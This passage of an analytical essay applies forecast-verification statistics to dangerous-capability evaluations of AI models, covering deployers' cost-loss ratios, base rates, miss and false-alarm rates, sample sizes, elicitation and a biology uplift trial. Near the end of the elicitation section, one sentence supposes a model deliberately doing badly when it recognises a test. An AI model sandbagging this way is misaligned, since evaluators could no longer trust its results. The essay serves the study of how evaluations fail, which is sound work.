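Either way it is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. The average of that squared difference is the Brier score, the most widely used score for probability forecasts. The Brier skill score is the improvement over always forecasting the base rate, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. By Murphy's 1966 result, it equals the users' total value. Reading a flag as a probability of 0.308 and a pass as 0.027 gives a Brier skill score of 0.17, the same as the ratio of the triangles.

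The total also depends on how users act on a forecast. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) compares two classifiers under the same even spread of costs. If users set their thresholds by reading the scores as probabilities, the expected loss is 0.33 for the first classifier and 0.23 for the second, so the second is better. If each user instead flags a share of cases set by their costs, the losses are 0.19 and 0.25, and the first is better. The paper also warns that an even spread may be unrealistic in many situations.

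### When most deployers can protect cheaply

Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, finds that a single number summarising the whole value curve can depend very strongly on the assumed spread of cost-loss ratios. In Richardson's example, heavy rain has a base rate of 2 per cent. The Brier skill score of the forecasts is only 0.06, but the user who gains most gets about 60 per cent of the value of perfect forecasts. Nearly all the value goes to users with low cost-loss ratios, and there are few of them if the ratios are spread evenly.

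The same thing can happen with a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose 100 deployers each have L = 100, and half of them can protect at a cost of 1. They all use the test from the running case.

| Protection cost C | Number of deployers | Saving each if free to ignore the test | Saving each if bound to follow it | Saving each from a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | −1.26 | 0.9 |
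| 5 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Total for all deployers | 100 | 119 | 31 | 335 |

In this population, 45 of the 100 deployers gain, compared with 28 under the even spread, and together they get 36 per cent of the perfect saving, up from 17 per cent. The even spread therefore understated the test's value for this population. If all 100 had to follow the test, the total saving would still be slightly positive, although 55 would lose.

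If protection becomes five times cheaper for everyone, with the test and the loss unchanged, the costs are 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and most deployers fall below the low end of the range. Only ten still gain, and the total saving falls to 32. Making the test binding would now cost the group a total of 104 per model. The Clayton score stays at 0.28. Having many deployers at low ratios therefore raises the total saving from a test as long as most of them stay above the probability of danger after a pass, and sharply reduces it once they fall below.

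The table also gives every deployer the same L. A company with L = 100,000 and C = 10,000 would have a ratio of 0.1, like the ten deployers in the middle row, but it would save 5,400 per model, about 45 times as much as all the deployers in the table combined. A total in money can therefore depend almost entirely on a few deployers with a lot at stake, even though each adds only one to a count of beneficiaries.

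If users' actual ratios have been collected, those ratios can replace the even spread. Rodwell (2020), at the European weather centre, calculated a "User Brier Score" from such ratios, using decisions such as whether to leave a campsite because of strong winds. The score was higher, and therefore worse, than the ordinary Brier score because the users had no interest in high probability thresholds. Richardson's rain forecasts, by contrast, were worth more to low-ratio users than the even spread implied, so we can't assume the even spread always errs in the same direction.

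*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) keeps the full curve, scoring forecasts of peak flu-season severity separately at each cost-loss ratio. It finds that most of the models add value for some range of ratios. A health department that knows its own ratio can look up the forecasts' value at that ratio without considering anyone else's.

### Averaging over a bounded interval

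Flores and colleagues propose a compromise for cases in which nobody knows how cost-loss ratios are distributed but people can agree on a lower and an upper bound. They average the extra expense over only the ratios between the bounds, treating them as equally likely. To calculate this average, one moves every forecast outside the interval to the nearest bound, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that the true outcomes would get if they were moved to the bounds and used as forecasts. Dividing the difference by the width of the interval gives the average, up to a constant factor.

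A medical example from Flores and colleagues shows that restricting the score to relevant thresholds can reverse a ranking. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, but different authorities put the threshold at 1.66, 2 or 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2 per cent. By the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, the tuned model was the worst, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66 and 3 per cent, the tuned model was the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. Its ordinary score was worse because it included mistakes that matter only at thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues report that the new ranking holds under moderate changes to the bounds, but not as the interval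 widens towards the full range from 0 to 1.

*GenCast* treats cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.2 as typical of severe weather. Using that interval for the test in the running case raises its share of the saving a perfect test would give from 17 to 47 per cent, and about nine tenths of the deployers in the interval gain. Moving the upper bound to 0.5 lowers the share to 23 per cent. Between 0.001 and 0.02, no deployer gains from the test, because all of them would go on protecting after a pass.

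## How false alarms, misses and the base rate change the range

At a base rate of 0.1, the test in the running case helps deployers with cost-loss ratios between 0.027 and 0.308. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous and the error rates stay the same, the range runs from about 0.0025 to 0.039, which is about an eighth as wide. The test then no longer helps a deployer with a ratio of 0.2 but does help one with a ratio of 0.01. Writing the limits as odds instead of probabilities makes the reason easier to see.

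### The two limits as odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a base rate of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The test flags 80 dangerous models for every 180 harmless ones, so the odds of danger after a flag are 4 to 9. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by H/F, which is 4 here. A pass multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F), which is 1/4 here, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 36.

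The deployer's cost-loss ratio also has to be in odds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{C}{L-C}.$$

The top of the right-hand fraction is what the deployer wastes by protecting against a harmless model, and the bottom is what it saves by protecting against a dangerous one. Following the test beats both always protecting and never protecting when

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-H}{1-F} \;<\; \frac{C}{L-C} \;<\; \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{H}{F}.$$

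In his paper on extreme losses, Stephenson expresses the same two conditions with a single number, φ, the user's odds divided by the base-rate odds. The user gains if φ is between (1 − H)/(1 − F) and H/F, which are 0.25 and 4 in the running case. With L = 100, the deployer with C = 20 has a φ of 2.25 and gains. The deployers with C = 50 and C = 1 have φ values of 9 and 0.09, so neither gains.

If we divide the upper limit by the lower one, the base rate cancels:

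$$\frac{H/F}{(1-H)/(1-F)} = \frac{H(1-F)}{F(1-H)} = \theta.$$

This is the odds ratio θ, which is 16 in the running case. The highest odds at which a deployer gains from this test are 16 times the lowest, however common dangerous models are. If H equals F, θ is 1 and there is no range.

The odds ratio, θ, can also change substantially when the Clayton score barely does. Removing half of Finley's tornado warnings by coin toss lowered his Clayton score only from 0.27 to 0.26, but by Stephenson's figures it lowered θ from 45 to 28. Most of the fall in θ came from the lower limit of the range, which rose by more than half.

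### What happens as danger becomes rarer

| Base rate | Range of cost-loss ratios | Upper limit ÷ lower limit, in odds | Clayton score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.039 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 to 0.31 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The test is equally good at separating dangerous from harmless models in every row. Its Clayton score falls for rare dangers because small odds and small probabilities are nearly the same thing, so both limits shrink roughly in proportion to the base rate, and so does the gap between them. For small s,

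$$\text{Clayton} \approx s\,\frac{H-F}{F(1-F)},$$

which is 3.75s for the running test. At a base rate of one in a thousand the score is below 0.004.

When a danger is rarer, fewer deployers do not necessarily gain from testing for it. On a logarithmic axis starting at 0.001, the value curve for Richardson's heavy-rain forecasts spreads out instead of crowding against the left edge. If as many deployers have cost-loss ratios between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, a test for a rare danger helps about as many of them as a test for a more common one.

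Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) note in *Equitability Revisited* that almost all the usual scores tend to zero or some other constant as events become rarer, whereas the logarithm of the odds ratio still carries information about skill. Many of those scores do so because rare events are harder to predict, so hit rates fall. The Clayton score would fall even if H and F stayed the same.

Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a measure base-rate independent if it can be calculated from H and F alone, as θ can. They argue that a forecasting system's score shouldn't depend on how many events occur, because the system has no control over that number. In their invented example, a system has H = 0.55 and F = 0.05 at a base rate of 0.1. The base rate rises to 0.3, and the forecasters adjust the system so that it again forecasts as many events as occur, which brings H to 0.65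 and F to 0.15. The Clayton score stays at 0.50, so anyone watching only that score would miss the drop in θ from 23 to 10.5. Had H and F stayed the same, the Clayton score would have risen to 0.66.

### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

Suppose the evaluators in the running case can halve either the miss rate, from 0.2 to 0.1, or the false alarm rate, but not both.

| Test | Range of cost-loss ratios | Clayton score | Peirce score | θ |
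|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running case | 0.027 to 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 16 |
| Misses halved | 0.014 to 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 36 |
| False alarms halved | 0.024 to 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 36 |

When the limits of the range are expressed as odds, halving the misses halves the lower limit and raises the upper one by an eighth. Halving the false alarms doubles the upper limit and reduces the lower one by a ninth. The two improvements are equally good by Peirce's score and by θ, but they suit different deployers. The savings per model for deployers with L = 100 who are free to ignore the test are as follows.

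| Protection cost C | Running case | Misses halved | False alarms halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.65 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

For a deployer that follows the test, cutting the miss rate by one percentage point saves 0.01 × s(L − C), and cutting the false alarm rate by one point saves 0.01 × (1 − s)C. These savings are equal when α equals the base rate, s. Deployers with cheaper protection (α < s) gain more from fewer misses, and those with more expensive protection (α > s) gain more from fewer false alarms. A deployer's preference can therefore change with the base rate even if its own costs stay the same. With C = 5, it prefers fewer misses at a base rate of 0.1 and fewer false alarms at a base rate of 0.01.

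When dangerous models are rare, halving the false alarms raises the Clayton score much more than halving the misses, and its relative advantage grows as they become rarer. At a base rate of 0.01, halving the misses raises the score from 0.036 to 0.042, while halving the false alarms doubles it to 0.073. Before either change, the test flags 8 dangerous models and 198 harmless ones out of 1,000, so removing half of the false alarms nearly doubles the share of flags that are right. Passes are already right 99.7 per cent of the time, so catching more dangerous models can raise that figure by only a fraction of a percentage point. At a base rate of 0.5 the two improvements raise the score equally, and at 0.9 halving the misses raises it more.

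Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, consider this a serious fault. They argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the literature that adequately measures skill at forecasting rare and severe events such as avalanches. They compare two sets of 511 forecasts, each with 5 hits and 500 correct forecasts of no event. Forecast A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and forecast B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Peirce's score is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B. Clayton's score is 0.498 for A and 0.823 for B, so the forecast that misses half of the avalanches scores higher.

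In the cost-loss model, A helps users with cost-loss ratios from 0.002 to 0.5, and B helps users with ratios from 0.01 to 0.83. The comparison is slightly uneven because there are only 6 events for A and 10 for B. B has the higher Clayton score because it helps users with ratios above 0.5, for whom protection costs more than half of the loss. Real studies have found few such users, so Ebert and Milne have a good case against using the Clayton score to count beneficiaries. However, a user with a ratio of 0.7 would gain from B but not from A.

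Ebert and Milne's other objection is about what philosophers call direction of fit. A forecaster tries to make predictions match the weather, so the weather should be the standard, as it is in Peirce's score but not in Clayton's. They remark that "I would have had a higher skill score if more tornadoes had occurred" is only a poor joke. This is a good reason not to rank testing organisations by their Clayton scores, since the score of the test in the running example would rise from 0.28 to 0.60 if half of all models were dangerous, even if the testers did no better work. It doesn't give a deployer a reason to avoid the score, because the deployer isn't trying to judge the testers.

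Ebert and Milne add that the extra weight Peirce's score gives to misses becomes a disadvantage when a severe event is common. That could matter for AI, because a capability that is rare in one year's models may be common in the next year's.

### Tests with no misses or no false alarms

If a test has no misses, the lower limit is zero. A pass then proves that the model is harmless, so even a deployer with very cheap protection can stop protecting after a pass. With F still at 0.2 and the base rate at 0.1, the range is 0 to 0.36. If a test has no false alarms, a flag proves danger, and every deployer whose protection costs less than the loss should act on it. With H at 0.8, the range is 0.022 to 1. The odds ratio is infinite in both cases, even though the ranges are very different.

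The width can also be very misleading at this extreme. At a base rate of 0.1, a test that never flags a harmless model but catches only one dangerous model in a hundred has a range from 0.099 to 1. Its Clayton score is 0.90, but its Peirce score is only 0.01. Nearly every deployer gains from this test, but none gains much. The deployer with C = 10, for example, saves only 0.09 per model, compared with 5.4 in the running case.

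A test that has made no mistakes so far may still have error rates above zero. Stephenson suggests adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss when estimating a hit rate from a small sample. If a test has flagged all five models known to be dangerous, this gives a hit rate of 6/7, not 1. With the running case's other numbers, the lower limit of the range is then about 0.02, so a deployer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should protect even when a model passes.

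He also warns that θ stops being meaningful when any of the four counts is zero, and that its precision depends mainly on the smallest count. Even if someone knew the truth about all 1,000 models in the running case, the 95 per cent confidence interval for θ would run from about 10 to 27, mostly because there are only 20 misses. Estimates are less reliable still for rare events. Hogan and colleagues calculate the average result of a forecast without skill on a score based on θ, which should be zero. With a base rate of 2 per cent and 1,000 forecasts, the average is about −0.5. Twenty random warnings for twenty events produce 0.4 hits on average and usually none, and with no hits the estimated θ is zero. The average score comes within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000 forecasts.

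### When the base rate is uncertain

So far the deployer has known the base rate. Suppose it knows only a lowest and a highest plausible value. To gain from the test at every base rate between them, its cost-loss ratio must be above the lower limit calculated from the highest base rate and below the upper limit calculated from the lowest. In odds, with o for the base-rate odds,

$$o_{\text{high}}\,\frac{1-H}{1-F} \;<\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;<\; o_{\text{low}}\,\frac{H}{F}.$$

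Some value of α satisfies this only if

$$\theta > \frac{o_{\text{high}}}{o_{\text{low}}}.$$

If the base rate could be anything from 0.02 to 0.2, the odds at the top of the range are 12.25 times the odds at the bottom. The running test's θ of 16 is just large enough to exceed this, so deployers with cost-loss ratios between 0.059 and 0.075 gain whichever base rate is right. If the base rate could be anything from 0.001 to 0.1, the odds differ by a factor of 111, and no deployer is sure to gain from the test. For example, a deployer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should leave even flagged models unprotected if the base rate is 0.001, but should protect even after a pass if it is 0.1. For any deployer to be sure of gaining across this wider range, a test with equal miss and false alarm rates would need both to be below about 8.7 per cent.

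The condition matters most when several people have to agree. If one board member thinks one model in a thousand is dangerous and another thinks one in ten is, they will never both think that following the running test is the best policy, whatever the company's costs are. If the company's cost-loss ratio is above 0.31, neither would ever protect, and if it is below 0.00025, both would always protect. Between those figures they prefer different policies, even though they agree on the test's accuracy.

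A deployer deciding for itself can use a less strict standard. Each policy's expected expense is linear in the base rate, so for a single model only the average base rate matters. If the deployer thinks 0.001 and 0.1 are equally likely, the average is 0.0505, and following the test is the best policy on average for cost-loss ratios between 0.013 and 0.175. The deployer with a ratio of 0.01 is still outside that range, so its best policy is to protect whatever the test result.

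### A base rate for models that keep improving

A deployer could estimate the base rate by counting past dangerous models, just as a forecaster can count how often it froze in past Januaries. Stephenson's rule, which adds one dangerous and one harmless model to the count, would give a rate above zero even if no past model had been dangerous. After eight harmless models it gives 1/10, the base rate in the running case. But the rule does not use the order in which the models appeared, so its estimate will be too low if each generation is more capable than the last. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy network would have been a very poor basis for predicting what GPT-6 Astra could do.

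It probably makes more sense to tie the base rate to a general measure of capability and assume that the odds of danger rise by the same factor with each step in capability. The table shows the results for an invented factor of four per generation, starting from a base rate of 0.01 and keeping the running test's error rates fixed.

| Generation | Base rate | Range of cost-loss ratios | Best policy for α = 0.05 | Best policy for α = 0.30 |
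|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.039 | Never protect | Never protect |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.010 to 0.14 | Follow the test | Never protect |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.039 to 0.39 | Follow the test | Follow the test |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.14 to 0.72 | Always protect | Follow the test |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.91 | Always protect | Always protect |

Each of these deployers finds the test useful for two generations, because the range spans a factor of 16 in odds and the odds rise fourfold per generation. More generally, if the odds rise by a factor g per generation, a test stays useful for about log θ / log g generations. Improving the test extends this period slowly, since doubling it to four generations would require a θ of 256, which means cutting both error rates from 20 per cent to about 6. If the odds rose tenfold per generation, the test in this example would be useful to a given deployer for little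 more than one generation.

The error rates are unlikely to stay the same, however. Ferro and Stephenson point out that H and F often change with the base rate, because whatever makes events more common can also make them easier or harder to forecast. For example, winter rain may have different causes from summer rain. Among newer AI models, the dangerous ones may be further past the threshold and so easier to catch, while the harmless ones may be closer to it and cause more false alarms, and either change would alter θ.

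Changing the definition of danger has a similar effect. Ferro and Stephenson show this with 6,266 forecasts of six-hourly rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, H and F both fell towards zero and θ rose without limit. A deployer therefore can't assume that the θ of a test for help with known biological weapons holds for novel ones.

A capability trend is also hard to estimate before anyone has found a dangerous model, because until then the data cover only models below the danger threshold. Someone has to judge how far away that threshold is, and it is more honest to give a range of base rates and check it against θ than to pick one number. The base rate also has to come from the right group of models, so a company that deploys a small, older model shouldn't use one meant for frontier models.

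The deployer also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. Suppose early results on a few of the test's tasks lead it to raise the base rate from 0.01 to 0.1. If the full test mostly repeats those tasks and then produces a flag, multiplying the odds by four would give a probability of 0.31. That is too high, because the flag adds little to what the deployer already knew, and the right figure is much closer to 0.1.

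## How often real evaluations miss or raise false alarms

The running case uses invented error rates. AI evaluators can't calculate real ones from past records, as a weather centre can, because for most models nobody finds out for certain whether the dangerous capability was there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives bioweapons as an example. Evaluators can't observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. H and F depend on how well results on such a substitute task match the dangerous capability.

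### Testing the test on reference models

To estimate H directly, run the evaluation on reference models that definitely have the capability and count how many it flags. Doing the same with models that definitely lack the capability gives an estimate of F. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to make it do something harmful.) Kaur also checked nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview and METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, both discussed below, don't estimate H or F either.

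Even a laboratory that published its counts would probably have few cases to count. Suppose a test flags 18 of 20 dangerous reference models and 2 of 20 harmless ones. The best estimates are a hit rate (H) of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.1, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 68 to 99 per cent for H and from about 1 to 32 per cent for F. At a base rate of 0.1, moving one rate to the end of its interval changes the range of deployers who benefit as follows.

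| Hit rate H | False alarm rate F | Range of cost-loss ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.012 to 0.50 |
| 0.683 | 0.100 | 0.038 to 0.43 |
| 0.988 | 0.100 | 0.0015 to 0.52 |
| 0.900 | 0.317 | 0.016 to 0.24 |
| 0.900 | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.89 |

Uncertainty about H mostly affects the lower limit, which varies by a factor of 25, while uncertainty about F mostly affects the upper limit. A deployer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.03 should follow the test if H is 0.9 but should protect against every model if H is 0.68. With 180 hits out of 200, the interval for H would shrink to about 85 to 94 per cent, but nobody has 200 independent frontier models to test. Testing twenty fine-tuned copies of one model gives less information than testing twenty separately trained models, because whatever hides the capability in one copy probably hides it in the others.

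The measured hit rate, H, also depends on the choice of reference models, because in the theory of Bova and colleagues tests are more likely to flag models further past the threshold. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the highest level of danger they detect falls short of the true level by some average amount. They flag a model past the threshold by half this average shortfall 39 per cent of the time, one past it by the full shortfall 63 per cent, and one past it by three times the shortfall 95 per cent. A laboratory that builds very dangerous reference models, so that it can be sure they are past the threshold, will therefore measure a higher H than it will get on the borderline models that come up for release.

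Estimating F has the reverse problem. A small, old model certainly lacks the capability, but an evaluation would easily pass it, and most false alarms presumably come from harmless models just below the threshold. Kaur considers F harder to estimate than H, because someone has to establish that the reference model is acceptable. Where F can't be estimated, Kaur suggests using an upper bound. This is usefully cautious for a deployer that would otherwise never protect. If F is at most 0.317 and H is 0.9, that deployer can safely act on flags whenever its cost-loss ratio is below 0.24.

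An easier but partial check is to test the same model again with stronger methods. If the stronger test finds the capability, the earlier test missed it. If it doesn't, the model may still have the capability, so repeated testing can only give a lower bound on the miss rate.

### Too few trials

Some misses are plain bad luck. Kaur works out how many for a common kind of safety test, in which evaluators send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. If each request has an independent probability p of getting one, the chance that n requests get none is

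$$(1-p)^n.$$

AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 requests. Suppose a model answers one request in a thousand harmfully, and a single harmful answer is enough to flag it. AdvBench would miss that model 59 per cent of the time, giving a hit rate, H, of 0.41. StrongREJECT, with 313 requests, would miss it 73 per cent of the time. Getting the miss rate below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 requests, but the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a model that answers one request in a hundred harmfully, 299 requests are enough.

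Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a model answers harmfully once in a thousand requests on average, a person who makes 3,000 independent requests has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The same formula gives F once we decide how often an acceptable model gives harmful answers. Kaur compares the dangerous model with one that gives them half as often. The results below are for AdvBench, with a base rate of 0.1, when a single harmful answer is enough to flag a model.

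| Harmful answers, dangerous model | Harmful answers, acceptable model | H | F | Range of cost-loss ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.079 to 0.16 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

At one in a thousand the test barely separates the two models, so few deployers gain from it. At one in a hundred a pass is strong evidence, but a flag is almost no evidence of danger because 93 per cent of acceptable models are flagged too. That test helps a deployer that would otherwise always protect, but barely helps one that would otherwise never protect, because a flag raises the probability of danger only from 0.10 to 0.11. Kaur makes a related point against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, which is that at a harm rate of one per cent, a clean result on 520 requests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer.

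All of this assumes independent requests. Real lists contain many variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If the requests come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ inside each group, the usual correction divides n by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 requests are worth about 153 independent ones. The miss rate for the one-in-a-thousand model rises from 59 to about 86 per cent. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula gives only an approximation, though correlation always makes an undeserved clean result more likely.

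People can easily lose track of what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would encounter.

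Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. For the one-in-a-thousand model, it would take about 4,400 clean requests to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Developers who publish only an attack success rate give H without F. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message builds on the answers to earlier ones.

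*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would matter for policy, runs independent trials and checks whether the results rule out a rate that high. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand, with a 5 per cent risk of error, takes about 3,000 trials if none succeeds and about 4,700 if one does. Clearing ten capabilities with the same overall risk takes about 5,300 trials without a success for each, using the simplest correction for multiple tests.

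Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a procedure that checks results as they come in and stops early, which reduces the average number of trials by up to 40 per cent when the capability is absent. Applying their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had reported a capability absent after too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. A pass from such an evaluation may still be right, but a deployer shouldn't lower its estimate of the danger much because of it.

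Evaluators cannot run the longest cyber tests thousands of times. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, an evaluator who made one attempt would miss the capability 70 per cent of the time. An evaluator who made three independent attempts would miss it 34 per cent of the time, and one who made ten would miss it 3 per cent of the time.

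Three successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the rate were 7 per cent, a run of ten attempts would have about an even chance of producing no successes. Counting completed steps preserves more information than counting finished attacks. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

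The 3 per cent figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. If all ten use the same instructions, tools and computing budget, a failing in any of these affects every attempt. Ten more attempts with the same setup would not help.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of drawing a capability out of a model. It includes the instructions, the tools, the computing budget and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model work through a long task. Elicitation can change a test's result greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a class of software flaws. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent when given one attempt and all of them when given several. With a danger threshold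 anywhere between 5 and 71 per cent, the model would have passed the first test and been flagged in the second.

An evaluation can miss a capability because its token budget is too small. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, and about 8 per cent of the shorter cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A fixed budget affects long tasks most, because the computing a model needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled person. Long tasks are also the most like a real attack. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

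AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large token budget. One recent model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 4 hours when it had 50 million. So dangerous models may not become easier to catch as they move further past the threshold. If the evaluator keeps the old budget, the hit rate may stay the same or even fall.

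It is also unclear when a budget is big enough. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds no amount of compute at which their performance stops rising. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit of its tests. AISI's solution is to test at several budgets and report the whole curve, so readers can see whether it had flattened when the test stopped. If it hadn't, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

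A pass can also go out of date quickly. In its April report, AISI said that Mythos Preview had failed to finish its other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before it. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the model had not finished Cooling Tower before. The April result may not have been a miss, since the newer checkpoint may simply be more capable, but a company that relied on that result for "Mythos Preview" would still have been wrong about the newer checkpoint.

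Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't put an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible. Bova and colleagues use the highest danger that any test detects as their estimate, which is likewise only a lower limit. Kaur's view that a clean result can be good evidence of safety is consistent with this, because it concerns the rate of harmful answers under the procedure the evaluators used. Kaur accepts that, without a further assumption, the result puts no limit on the rate in real use, where the requests are different.

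The problem is a little smaller for misuse because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators only have to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could do. Evaluators may also have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. Publishing the weights removes these advantages, since anyone can then fine-tune the model for as long as they like. The same test can have a higher miss rate for a publisher of open weights than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the publisher's definition of "capability present" has to cover much more determined attackers.

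A deployer that relies on academic papers instead of commissioning its own tests is likely to see even weaker elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a general capability index. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21 per cent disclosed in the full text whether it was switched on. These papers don't test for dangerous capabilities, but a reader could easily mistake a finding that AI fails at a task for a passed safety test.

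A model may also do badly on purpose when it recognises a test. If so, a hit rate measured on reference models that don't do this will be too high.

### High biology scores and a disappointing laboratory trial

The best evidence of possible false alarms comes from biology. By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, notes in a February post that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Leading models have since matched or beaten human experts on the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology with software work and require the model to act as well as answer. Novices also benefit, at least on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in biology, in which novices with language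 models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

An evaluation based on such scores would flag these models as able to help a novice in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this, the 153-participant trial that CSIS described. The participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind not known to cause disease.

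Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped somewhat, or not at all, but they probably didn't triple the success rate. Judging from the participants' records, the scores may have failed to carry over partly because the models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices lacked the background to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

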